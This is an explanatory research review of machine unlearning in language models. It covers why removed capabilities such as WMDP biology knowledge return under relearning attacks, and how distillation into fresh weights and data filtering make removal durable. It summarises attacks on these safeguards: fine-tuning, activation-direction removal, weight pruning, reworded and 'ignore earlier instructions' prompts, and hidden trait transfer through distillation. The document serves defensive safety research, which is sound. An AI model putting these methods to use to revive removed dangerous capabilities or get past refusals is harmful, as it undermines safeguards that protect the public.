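# Distillation and knowledge localization as ways to make unlearning resist relearning

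## Why do language models quickly relearn what they were made to unlearn?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge or a specific ability and keeps the rest. Much of the current work concerns large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. A model stores what it learns in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Web text teaches models things that developers don't want them to know, such as information that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system. Developers usually respond by training the model to refuse harmful requests. But determined users often get around refusals, and refusals offer little protection once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who has them can continue training the model.

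Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model so that nobody can elicit it, but after most methods, a little fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of data) tends to bring the capability back. Two lines of work try to prevent this. Distillation trains a fresh or heavily damaged network to reproduce the outputs of an unlearned model. Localization arranges training so that the unwanted knowledge collects in known parameters that developers can later delete.

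### Unlearning a capability

Unlearning has a narrower meaning in data protection, where a developer who is asked to delete someone's records tries to produce the model that training without those records would have produced. The training data then splits cleanly into records to remove and data that can stay. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) distinguishes this from unlearning a capability, where the aim is a model that is bad at something, wherever it learned the skill. For capability unlearning, the forget set contains examples of the unwanted capability, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should still be able to do. Neither set has to be part of the training data.

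Unlearning methods are usually tested on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Its biology forget set contains papers on risky topics, and its retain set contains papers on general biology. Random guessing gets about 25% of the questions right, so a method looks successful when it lowers a model's score to roughly that level without hurting its scores elsewhere.

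A low score can come about in two ways, though. Under suppression, the weights still hold the capability and the model merely fails to show it. Under removal, the weights no longer hold it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave removal an exact definition. Let $Y$ be the true answer to some question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Then $U$ has fully removed the answer if and only if

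$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. Imagine that it had been 1949 and that the model had learned that instead. After real removal the weights should look the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess, and no one can compute it directly for a real network. So in practice researchers attack the model and see what comes back.

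### How the common methods work

Gradient difference (GradDiff) is the plainest of the common methods. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Both terms are cross-entropy, the usual language-model training loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The minus sign reverses training on the forget set, so each update makes the forget text less likely while the retain term preserves ordinary performance. Deeb and Roger set the balance with a coefficient on the retain term, and when it is zero the method becomes plain gradient ascent. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the forget term can keep changing the weights long after the model's answers have turned to nonsense, and only the retain term keeps the rest of the model's performance from collapsing too.

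Entropy maximization (MaxEnt) replaces that open-ended push with a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = L_{\text{uniform}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions on forget text and a uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The term reaches zero when the predictions are uniform, and then it no longer pushes the model to change. The retain term is ordinary cross-entropy, as in GradDiff.

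Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = L_{\text{misdirect}}(\theta) + L_{\text{preserve}}(\theta)$$

and both terms are mean squared errors on activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes at each layer. On forget text, the first term drives the activations at chosen layers towards a random direction. On retain text, the second keeps them close to those of the original model. An RMU model typically produces gibberish when a hazardous topic comes up and behaves normally otherwise.

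All three losses measure only the outputs of the network or of some of its layers, so none directly penalizes knowledge that remains in the weights. If a small change is enough to scramble the output whenever virology comes up, the loss is already low, and little gradient is left to remove the stored facts.

### How a relearning attack works

A relearning attack tests for this by fine-tuning the unlearned model, usually on forget data. The procedure is roughly as follows.

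1. Measure the unlearned model on held-out forget examples, which the attack will not train on.
2. Fine-tune it on the attack data, and repeat the measurement every so many steps.
3. Go back to the unlearned model and do it all again with other learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each update).
4. At every step count, keep the result that is best for the attacker.

A relearning curve plots the recorded forget loss or forget accuracy against training steps or tokens. Its starting point shows how well the method suppressed the capability, but very little about how long the suppression will last. The more useful number is how many steps or tokens the model needs to return to baseline, meaning the forget loss or accuracy of a model without any unlearning. A model can start with a very high forget loss and still return to baseline within a few steps.

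The search over learning rates matters because a defence can look good if the attack is badly tuned. Lee and colleagues ran 500 steps of relearning at several learning rates and showed the worst case for the defender in bold. Deeb and Roger found this problem with RepNoise, a method built to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. When they tried more learning rates and training lengths, they recovered the accuracy that fine-tuning the original model gives.

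### The evidence from 2024

When a relearning attack trains a model on the forget set, the model may simply be learning the material afresh. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) addressed this objection by choosing attack data that did not contain the answers. The paper calls these attacks "benign", though an earlier version, *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, called them "targeted".

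They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, and applied gradient ascent to the small model Phi-1.5 to unlearn 200 pairs about ten of them. For each author, they picked one book, removed every pair that mentioned it, and fine-tuned the unlearned model on a sample of the remaining pairs. In one example, the unlearned model answered with a wrong title, but after relearning on pairs about a different book by the same author, it gave the correct one, *Le Petit Sultan*. In a similar test, they trained Llama-2-7b on the Harry Potter novels, unlearned them, and then fine-tuned the model on passages that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". The model could then name her again. In both settings, relearning recovered the missing keyword more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been shallow. Success fell as unlearning went further, and on TOFU it also fell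 when relearning ran beyond 40 steps.

For WMDP, the attack data were general paragraphs that GPT wrote from public articles. On a sample question about influenza, the GPT-4 grader gave the original Zephyr-7B model a score of 8, the unlearned model 1, and the relearned model 8. The score measures how relevant an answer is to the question, not whether it is correct.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared RMU with negative preference optimization (NPO), a more controlled relative of gradient ascent, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary safety-training method that teaches a model to refuse. It measured accuracy on the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP, where the unprotected Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%.

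| Method | After unlearning or safety training | After fine-tuning on 5 forget examples | After fine-tuning on 10 retain examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Ten general examples cannot teach a model the answers to more than a thousand specialist questions. The abstract's description of these examples as "unrelated" is slightly overstated, since the retain set includes general biology, but the set was built not to overlap with the forget material. With 1,000 retain examples, all three models recovered completely. NPO held up best against the small attacks, but it had also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it to 57.1%.

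Some of the attacks involved no training. Łucki and colleagues computed, layer by layer, the average difference between the activations of the original model and those of the unlearned one, and removed that direction while the model ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, about the same as before unlearning. Deleting 0.9% of its weights instead raised its score to 54.0%. Neither operation can add knowledge about viruses, so the model must still have had it. The best explanation for quick relearning is therefore that the model has very little to relearn, and fine-tuning mostly undoes a small change. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with Jain and colleagues' 2023 account, in which fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay as they were.

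Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. They took largely unrelated facts, such as the years in which 20th-century events happened, unlearned them all, and split them at random into two parts, T and V. The attack fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and they measured accuracy only on V. Knowing when one event happened does not help with the date of an unrelated event, so any facts the model recovers on V were still in its weights. They used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V, and tried GradDiff, RMU and training on random wrong answers. They unlearned from plain text and attacked with multiple-choice questions so that the result would not depend on one format. For facts from pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack was at least 88% of the original model's after the same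 attack, for every method. The unlearning was strong enough to lower forget accuracy but cost at most 5% of retain accuracy. Even when they strengthened RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25%, the attack still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

Deeb and Roger found an exception when they first taught the model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. Recovery dropped below 35% for GradDiff and for wrong-answer training, though it stayed high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to remove. They tried only one such dataset, and Hu and colleagues did recover fine-tuned facts on TOFU, so the exception doesn't always hold. Still, it is a reason to trust benchmarks of invented facts less than tests on pretrained knowledge.

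The test can also miss knowledge that remains. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not recover V even though V was still there. A low recovery rate is therefore weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high rate is that it remains.

### What later work found

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed the result on other models and methods. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that gradient ascent lowered the open model Yi-6B's score on the forgotten material from 78.90 to 0.00, and that a relearning attack raised it back to 78.21. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that models unlearned with representation misdirection recovered fully after fine-tuning on a few forget samples or related ones. Attacks that used biology data could also revive cybersecurity knowledge.

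Newer methods slow relearning somewhat. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with its method, DareU, relearned TOFU facts more slowly than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but did not match a model retrained without those facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports lower accuracy after Deeb and Roger's attack when its technique, MCU, is added to an existing method. The comparison is fair because it matches checkpoints (saved copies of a model) that had the same forget accuracy before the attack. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method had the best combined judge score of eight on one TOFU split before any attack, but that both it and PDU, a recent competitor, got worse after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forget set.

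Relearning tests can easily mislead. According to *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a checkpoint can look robust when the attacker has only retain data, yet recover most of the forgotten content once the attacker also has forget data. Attacks using both kinds of data recovered the most from every method. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on a modest attack budget, and Adaptive-RMU regained 30. The versions that recovered little after large changes were ones whose general behaviour had already collapsed. A flat relearning curve is therefore evidence of robust unlearning only if the model still works.

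### The filtered model as the standard

Deeb and Roger also objected to counting steps to recovery without a baseline. If a model takes 200 steps to regain a capability, we can't tell from that number alone whether the model kept hidden knowledge or learned the capability afresh. The baseline is a filtered model, which some papers, including that of Lee and colleagues, call the oracle. It is trained from scratch on the same data with the forget material left out, so its relearning curve shows how fast a model learns the capability for the first time. The comparison has to be about relearning speed, because Lee and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly still relearns far faster than the oracle does.

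O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models at a larger scale than earlier work. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of them first removed documents related to biological threats. The strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, including a good deal of harmless text. The weaker filter sent flagged documents from the last phase of training to a small classifier, which let some of them back in.

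Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so they discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the strongly filtered model scored 24.4%, about chance, against 36.3% for the unfiltered one. On the 868 multiple-choice questions it scored 35.4% against 43.0%, so it kept some knowledge or some skill at guessing.

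The attack fine-tuned the models on two passes over the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Results were averaged over four runs, two that updated all the weights and two that trained only a small add-on set of weights (LoRA). For comparison, the unfiltered model was put through circuit breaking, a post-training method that, like RMU, scrambles the activations on harmful text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training baselines did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biothreat scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

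How strong an attack this was becomes clearer next to the earlier ones. O'Brien and colleagues collected the largest budgets that other papers had used to recover dual-use biology knowledge from models of at least a billion parameters:

| Work | Unique examples | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 |
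| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 |

Each figure is the maximum from any experiment in the paper, and the smaller budgets were usually enough to break the defence.

Filtering has limits as a standard. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues examined another group's models, trained on data without toxic text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They guess that a model can pick up a tendency to be toxic, or to comply with harmful requests, without any particular documents, whereas it learns facts about a virus from a small number of texts.

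A filtered model can also learn the removed facts if it is trained on enough of the forget set, which contains them. Łucki and colleagues accept that relearning through further training is unavoidable, but they criticize unlearning because the relearning is so fast. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this speed in a much smaller model, with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia with biology as the forget topic. They counted the forget tokens needed to bring the biology loss back to the baseline. An RMU model needed 13 million, a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science as well needed 92 million. All three models reached the baseline, and the filtered ones needed at most about seven times as many tokens as the RMU model.

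O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attack was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the number used to train the models. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make and a dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. But they did not test how attack strength depends on the effort put into the data. A reasonable goal for a removal method is therefore a model that relearns no faster than one that never had the knowledge.

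## Why does distilling an unlearned model into new weights leave the capability behind?

In small experiments, distillation has come close to making unlearning resist relearning. A developer first applies ordinary, shallow unlearning to a model, then trains a second network, starting from random weights, to reproduce that model's outputs. The second network learns the unlearned model's behavior without copying the weights that still hold the capability.

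### What a student learns from a teacher's probabilities

In distillation, one model (the teacher) supplies the training targets for another (the student). Both models receive the same text. At each position the teacher gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the student until its probabilities agree. Lee and colleagues used forward KL divergence as the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_S) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid x)}{p_S(v \mid x)}\right]$$

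Here $x$ is the text so far, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. "Forward" means that the loss weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the loss is high when the student gives little probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, and the gradient of this loss with respect to the student's logit for token $v$ is $p_S(v) - p_T(v)$.

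The formula doesn't contain the token that actually came next in the text. Ordinary pretraining does use that token, and the pretraining gradient is $p_S(v) - 1$ for the true token and $p_S(v)$ for every other token.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and a piece of forget text continues with A. A MaxEnt teacher, which unlearning has pushed towards a uniform distribution, gives each token a probability of 0.25. A half-trained student gives them 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

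| | A (true) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient in ordinary pretraining | −0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient in distillation | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so pretraining would raise A. Distillation lowers A a little and raises D until all four probabilities are equal, at which point the loss has fallen from 0.12 nats (the natural-log unit of KL divergence) to zero. If the text had continued with C instead, the pretraining row would change and the distillation row would stay the same. The distillation update therefore carries no information about which token was right, and training on a billion more tokens of the same kind would add none.

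The student must learn to tell forget text from retain text, because it has to give flat predictions on forget text and normal predictions on retain text. With Korean and English, the script alone is enough to distinguish them. The true token also becomes part of the student's input at the next position, but the teacher's target there is flat again, so the loss doesn't reward the student for using it.

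### Matching a filtered model's outputs

Whether distillation leaves the capability behind depends heavily on the student's starting weights, not only on the outputs it copies. Lee and colleagues showed this with an idealized form of unlearning, in which the model is trained to match a real filtered model instead of an estimate of one.

In the language setting, where Korean was the capability to remove, the models had about 100 million parameters and a scaled-down version of Google's Gemma 2 architecture. The reference model trained on one billion tokens of English and one billion tokens of Korean, and the filtered model trained only on the English. In the arithmetic setting, the models had about 300 million parameters, and the data mixed English text with equations and simple word problems. The reference model trained on all four operations, and the filtered model trained on addition and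 subtraction but not multiplication and division.

They then distilled the filtered model into two students. One started from the reference model's weights, which already held the unwanted capability, and the other started from random weights. The distillation text covered the forget material, since it included Korean in one setting and all four operations in the other. In both settings the KL loss approached zero for both students, so their outputs on this kind of text nearly matched the filtered model's.

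Finally, they attacked all three models with 500 steps of fine-tuning on the forget data, about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001 and measured performance every five steps. The pretrained student relearned quickly, while the random student relearned about as fast as the filtered model. This pattern held at every learning rate.

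The pretrained student's advantage in learning Korean must have come from its initial weights rather than from the distillation text, half of which was Korean. The random student trained on the same text with the same targets, and afterward it learned Korean no more readily than a model that had never seen the language.

A little algebra shows how two models with the same outputs can learn at different speeds. When an attacker fine-tunes on forget text, the gradient on the weights is

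$$\nabla_\theta L = J_\theta(x)^\top \left(p_\theta(x) - y\right)$$

where $y$ is 1 for the true token and 0 for the rest, and $J_\theta(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. Output matching makes $p_\theta(x)$ the same in both models, so the error term in brackets is the same too. It puts no constraint on $J_\theta(x)$, which depends on how the network computes its output. In a network that still contains the machinery for Korean, a small step in the right direction can switch a lot of it back on. And once the outputs match, distillation has almost no gradient left with which to remove it.

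The students matched the filtered model on the kinds of text used in training, but their outputs might have differed on some unusual prompt. Still, however closely an unlearned model's outputs match a filtered model's, the comparison can't certify that the knowledge is gone. This is a problem for methods that aim for such a match. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) estimates the filtered model's outputs on forget text and distills that estimate into the original model, while a second KL term preserves the original model's predictions on retain text. The loss is lowest when the model matches its teacher, so extra training can't overshoot as it does with gradient ascent. This makes training more stable, but Lee and colleagues' result suggests that even a perfect estimate might leave a model that relearns fast.

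The random student's robustness probably doesn't come only from its weights being far from the original ones. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that moving an unlearned model further in weight space makes it harder to attack, but *Distance Is Not Enough* found that overall distance predicts robustness poorly, because a random or destructive change can move the weights a long way while wrecking the model. It also found that it matters more whether the change affects the weights the forget material depends on. Starting from random weights replaces all the weights, including those, so nobody has to find them.

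### Unlearn-and-Distill

In practice nobody has a filtered model to copy. If a developer had one, there would be no need to unlearn anything. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with an ordinary unlearned model and called the procedure Unlearn-and-Distill:

1. Unlearn the capability in the reference model with GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU, using small labelled forget and retain sets.
2. Create a student with the same architecture and random weights.
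3. Distill the unlearned model into the student on the original pretraining data, without labels, for as many update steps as the original training took.

The labelled examples came to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Filtering would need a label for all of it.

With all three methods and in both settings, the distilled student relearned more slowly than its unlearned teacher. In some cases its relearning curve came close to the filtered model's. The improvement appeared both with the attacker's best learning rate at each step and with the average over all learning rates. This is the main evidence that distillation turns suppression into something like removal. It is stronger than the oracle-matching result because the teachers here still had the capability in their weights.

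The attack was larger than most earlier ones, but its eight million tokens were only 0.8% of the Korean text that the reference model had trained on. Curves that stay close to the filtered model's over that range could separate with more training.

RMU in the arithmetic setting was the weak case. Its student still did better than the RMU model alone, but it relearned faster than the students of the other teachers. The reference model scored 87.5% on addition and subtraction and 86.8% on multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues swept eight learning rates for each method and picked the best trade-off:

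| Arithmetic teacher | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MaxEnt, chosen setting | 80% | 1.3% |
| RMU, chosen setting | 62% | 6.8% |
| RMU, weakest setting tried | 76% | 22.8% |
| RMU, one step stronger than chosen | 52% | 3.5% |

No RMU setting both removed the target capability well and preserved the model's other skills. Pushing forget accuracy down to 3.5% reduced the model's addition and subtraction performance by a third or more. This suggests that the quality of distillation depends on how well the teacher balances forgetting against retaining other skills.

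This is probably right, but the two halves of the trade-off should have different effects. A teacher that is poor at addition will produce a student that is poor at addition, and it is hard to see why that would help the student relearn multiplication. The remaining 6.8% is the more likely cause. Accuracy also understates the problem because it misses cases where the right answer had a raised probability but ranked second or third. RMU never directly trains the output probabilities on forget text, so there is no reason to expect them to be flat.

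The language setting complicates this explanation a little. RMU had a worse trade-off there too, raising the English loss by more than 0.5 at every learning rate Lee and colleagues tried, while MaxEnt never raised it by more than 0.06. Yet they remarked on a disappointing student only in arithmetic. Two settings and one weak result are not enough to determine exactly how good a teacher has to be.

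### What can still pass through the outputs

The simple explanation is that the hidden capability sits in the teacher's weights and the student receives only the teacher's outputs, so the capability stays behind. This holds as long as the outputs are free of the capability, but real teachers fail to meet that condition in several ways.

Suppose the unlearned teacher in the four-token example gives 0.28 to the true token A and 0.24 to each of the others. A student with flat probabilities would have a loss of only 0.0023 nats, which would look like a perfect match on a plot. But the gradient would still push the student's probability for A up. If the teacher favors the true token in this way throughout the forget text, a student that trains for long enough can learn from this small bias.

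The MaxEnt teacher for Korean had a tilt of this sort. Its loss on Korean text rose from 3.47 to 12.38. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so a uniform guess gives a loss of $\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.45$. The gap of 0.07 means that the teacher gave the true token about 7% more probability, on a geometric average, than a uniform guess would. Some of that may only reflect knowledge that some tokens are more common than others. The tilt was evidently not enough to make the student relearn quickly.

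GradDiff teachers fail in the other direction. They reached a Korean loss above 30, far worse than guessing, because the method pushes the true token's probability towards zero. In the four-token vocabulary, a teacher that puts a third on each of B, C and D and almost nothing on A would reveal that A is the true token. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, forward KL puts little pressure on the student to copy that near-zero probability. If the student gives the true token a small probability $q$ instead, the penalty is only about $q$. This may be why GradDiff teachers still produced robust students, although Lee and colleagues did not test that explanation.

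Text outside the forget set can leak as well. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows an extreme case. It assigns random labels to random inputs, so a teacher can only memorize them. It then trains a student on the teacher's logits for some of the examples and tests it on the others. In the simplest version both models are linear. A linear teacher's logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a student with as many independent examples as there are weights can solve for the teacher's weights exactly and then predict the labels of examples it never saw. Unlike a linear model, a deep network can have a capability that doesn't show in its outputs on ordinary text, and Unlearn-and-Distill depends on this.

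Larger networks also learn things from a teacher that their training text doesn't cover. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) distills teachers on outside data and finds that students gain some ability in domains that only the teachers had trained on, though they often lose it when they move on to another teacher. So a developer who distills from a teacher that hasn't been unlearned can't rely on removing the forget documents from the distillation text. Even on a harmless microbiology paper, the teacher's probabilities for the next words may include details from the papers the developer removed.

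That is why Lee and colleagues change the teacher, not the text. In the language setting, about half of their distillation data was forget text. This does no harm when the teacher's outputs on that text are uninformative, and it may help by training the student to give uninformative outputs there too. But if unlearning worked on the labelled examples and missed, say, virology written as a patent or a forum post, the teacher will predict that text as well as the original model did, and the student will learn it from those predictions.

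The unlearned teacher in effect filters the training data, so no separate filter is needed. Where its outputs are noise, the student learns nothing useful, much as if the document weren't there. The quality of the result therefore depends on how well the teacher separates text to forget from text to keep. Korean is very easy to separate from English. Multiplication is harder to separate from addition, though a symbol or phrase usually identifies it. The fresh-weights experiments did not include anything like dangerous biology, which blends gradually into ordinary biology. For the WMDP questions, Lee and colleagues started from a pretrained Gemma-2-2B and only partly damaged its weights.

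### Hidden traits and shared starting points

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, looks at first like a direct counterexample. They found that a language model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a teacher prompted to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes starts to say that it loves cats. The effect appeared reliably in models of the GPT-4.1 family and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. An unlearned teacher might pass on knowledge of virology through ordinary English text in the same way.

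The theory that Cloud and colleagues gave for this depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose that the teacher's weights are $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that includes the trait, and that the student starts at $\theta_0$. On any input, the outputs of the two differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is again the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights. With a squared-error loss, one training step of size $\eta$ moves the student by $\Delta\theta = \eta J^\top J \delta$, and so

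$$\delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta \, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step never moves the student away from $\delta$, whatever the input. Training the student to match the teacher on numbers therefore tends to transfer the teacher's other changes too, including the trait. The argument fails when the student starts from different weights, because $\delta$ is then neither small nor a description of what the teacher learned. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independent weights.

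On this account, Unlearn-and-Distill is safe as long as the student's initial random weights differ from the ones the teacher's pretraining started from. Later work has weakened the account. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model, but that it can also occur across different models when the queries are broad in meaning, as the text in a pretraining corpus is.

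The most thorough test so far comes from Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small open models with known training histories, mostly versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. In one set of experiments the teacher had a favourite animal and the student trained on the teacher's numbers. They counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did:

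| What the Pythia teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point is not necessary, but it makes a large difference. The biggest effects between different models often appeared after long training that also damaged the student's general ability.

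In a second set of experiments, the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, which is closer to Unlearn-and-Distill. These results are more worrying, because the teacher's animal preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage. The training text had no animal words in it, but the teacher's probabilities covered animal tokens, and the teacher ranked tokens related to its favourite animal in its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the untuned model did. Transfer dropped sharply when Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from a version of the loss that uses only the teacher's top tokens. Almost none remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, though some survived within the same model.

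The objection is less mysterious now. The preference passed from the smaller model to the larger one almost entirely through the probabilities on animal names, so the leak could have been measured in the outputs. This is the same problem as the imperfect teacher. The transfer that survived within the same model could count as hidden, though Tang and colleagues can't rule out that some related tokens stayed in the loss. That is a modest reason to prefer new weights.

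The analogy is also loose. Tang and colleagues' teachers would state their preference when asked, while an unlearned teacher has been trained to stop showing the capability. A taste for bears is also much simpler to transmit than the ability to read Korean. The closest thing to a direct test is still how quickly the distilled student relearns. If the teacher's outputs had carried large amounts of hidden Korean, the students would have relearned much faster than the filtered model, and in the better cases they didn't.

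Tang and colleagues also compared checkpoints from different points in a 143,000-step pretraining run. A student taken at step 2,000 picked up almost nothing from fully trained teachers, and the ability to acquire a preference appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000. A randomly initialized student starts even earlier, so it may be unreceptive at first. But distillation is its pretraining, and if it develops in the same way, it will become receptive long before the run ends. Nobody has checked whether a random student starts to pick up suppressed capabilities at that point.

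Researchers also disagree about the cause of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, the small add-on weights that most of these experiments train. But Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia-160M while updating all the weights with plain gradient descent, so add-on weights aren't always necessary.

### Distilling a model back into its own weights

Many recent unlearning methods called distillation keep the original weights. The oracle-matching experiment gives a reason to expect that this approach, known as self-distillation, will not stop relearning. An early example is UNDIAL (Dong and colleagues, 2024), which lowers the scores of the unwanted tokens in a copy of the model's own outputs and trains the model to match the result. Lee and colleagues compared UNDIAL with other methods over up to 500 relearning steps, and only their own method, which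 partly noises the weights before distilling, stayed robust at every attack strength.

A model told to behave as though it had never known about Harry Potter will mostly do so, with little effect on general questions, but anyone who controls the prompt can remove the instruction. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) therefore uses the prompted model as the teacher and the same model without the prompt as the student. For each question, the student learns to match the teacher's raw logits on the 1,000 tokens that the teacher scores highest, and only for the first token of the answer. A refusal is usually apparent from the first word, and Zhong, Yang and Zhu found that matching later tokens did little for forgetting and damaged general ability.

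This takes very little data. The Harry Potter experiment used 100 questions totaling 1,319 tokens, plus 914 tokens of unrelated questions, while the books run to about 1.44 million tokens. On 500 questions, Llama-3.2-3B's overlap with the correct answers (measured by ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences) fell from 39.99 to 5.98, while UNDIAL only reduced it to 29.09. Llama's MMLU score stayed at about 61.5%. On the biology part of WMDP, Zephyr-7B's score dropped from 63.7% to 29.4%.

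Zhong and colleagues tested the result in three ways, and none of them changed the weights:

- They added a prompt that told the model to ignore earlier instructions. The prompted teacher's overlap score went from 4.52 back up to 37.62, while DUET's went from 5.98 to 7.27.
- They rewrote the questions as academic research or as fan fiction and asked each one ten times. DUET gave up the information in 35.6% of cases, slightly better than gradient ascent at 39.8%, and they acknowledge that it remains vulnerable.
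- They asked the model to continue passages instead of answering questions. DUET's overlap score was 7.14, against 26.48 for the original model.

The reverse-prompt result shows that the instruction has moved from the prompt into the weights, but not that the knowledge has left them. A few thousand tokens of training at a low learning rate, aimed at the first word of each answer, is very unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of a series of novels. The refusal-trained models of Łucki and colleagues had also learned to decline, and they soon recovered the capability under fine-tuning. Until someone fine-tunes a DUET model, the safest assumption is that it would behave the same way.

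*Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that handle images, and reports that the distilled model stays stable under reverse prompts that break the prompted teacher. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) steers a large model with two small auxiliary models while it runs, then distills the combined system into the large model for convenience, to avoid running three models at once.

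*SHRED* (2026) is the exception because it was tested against a relearning attack. It trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of certain tokens. The attack fine-tuned the unlearned model on 40 examples from a TOFU forget set for 200 steps, and the paper compared the result with a model retrained without that set. The paper describes its method as resilient. If the result held up under a larger attack on knowledge from pretraining, it would be evidence against the view that resisting relearning requires new weights. TOFU is a weaker test because its facts are invented and taught by fine-tuning.

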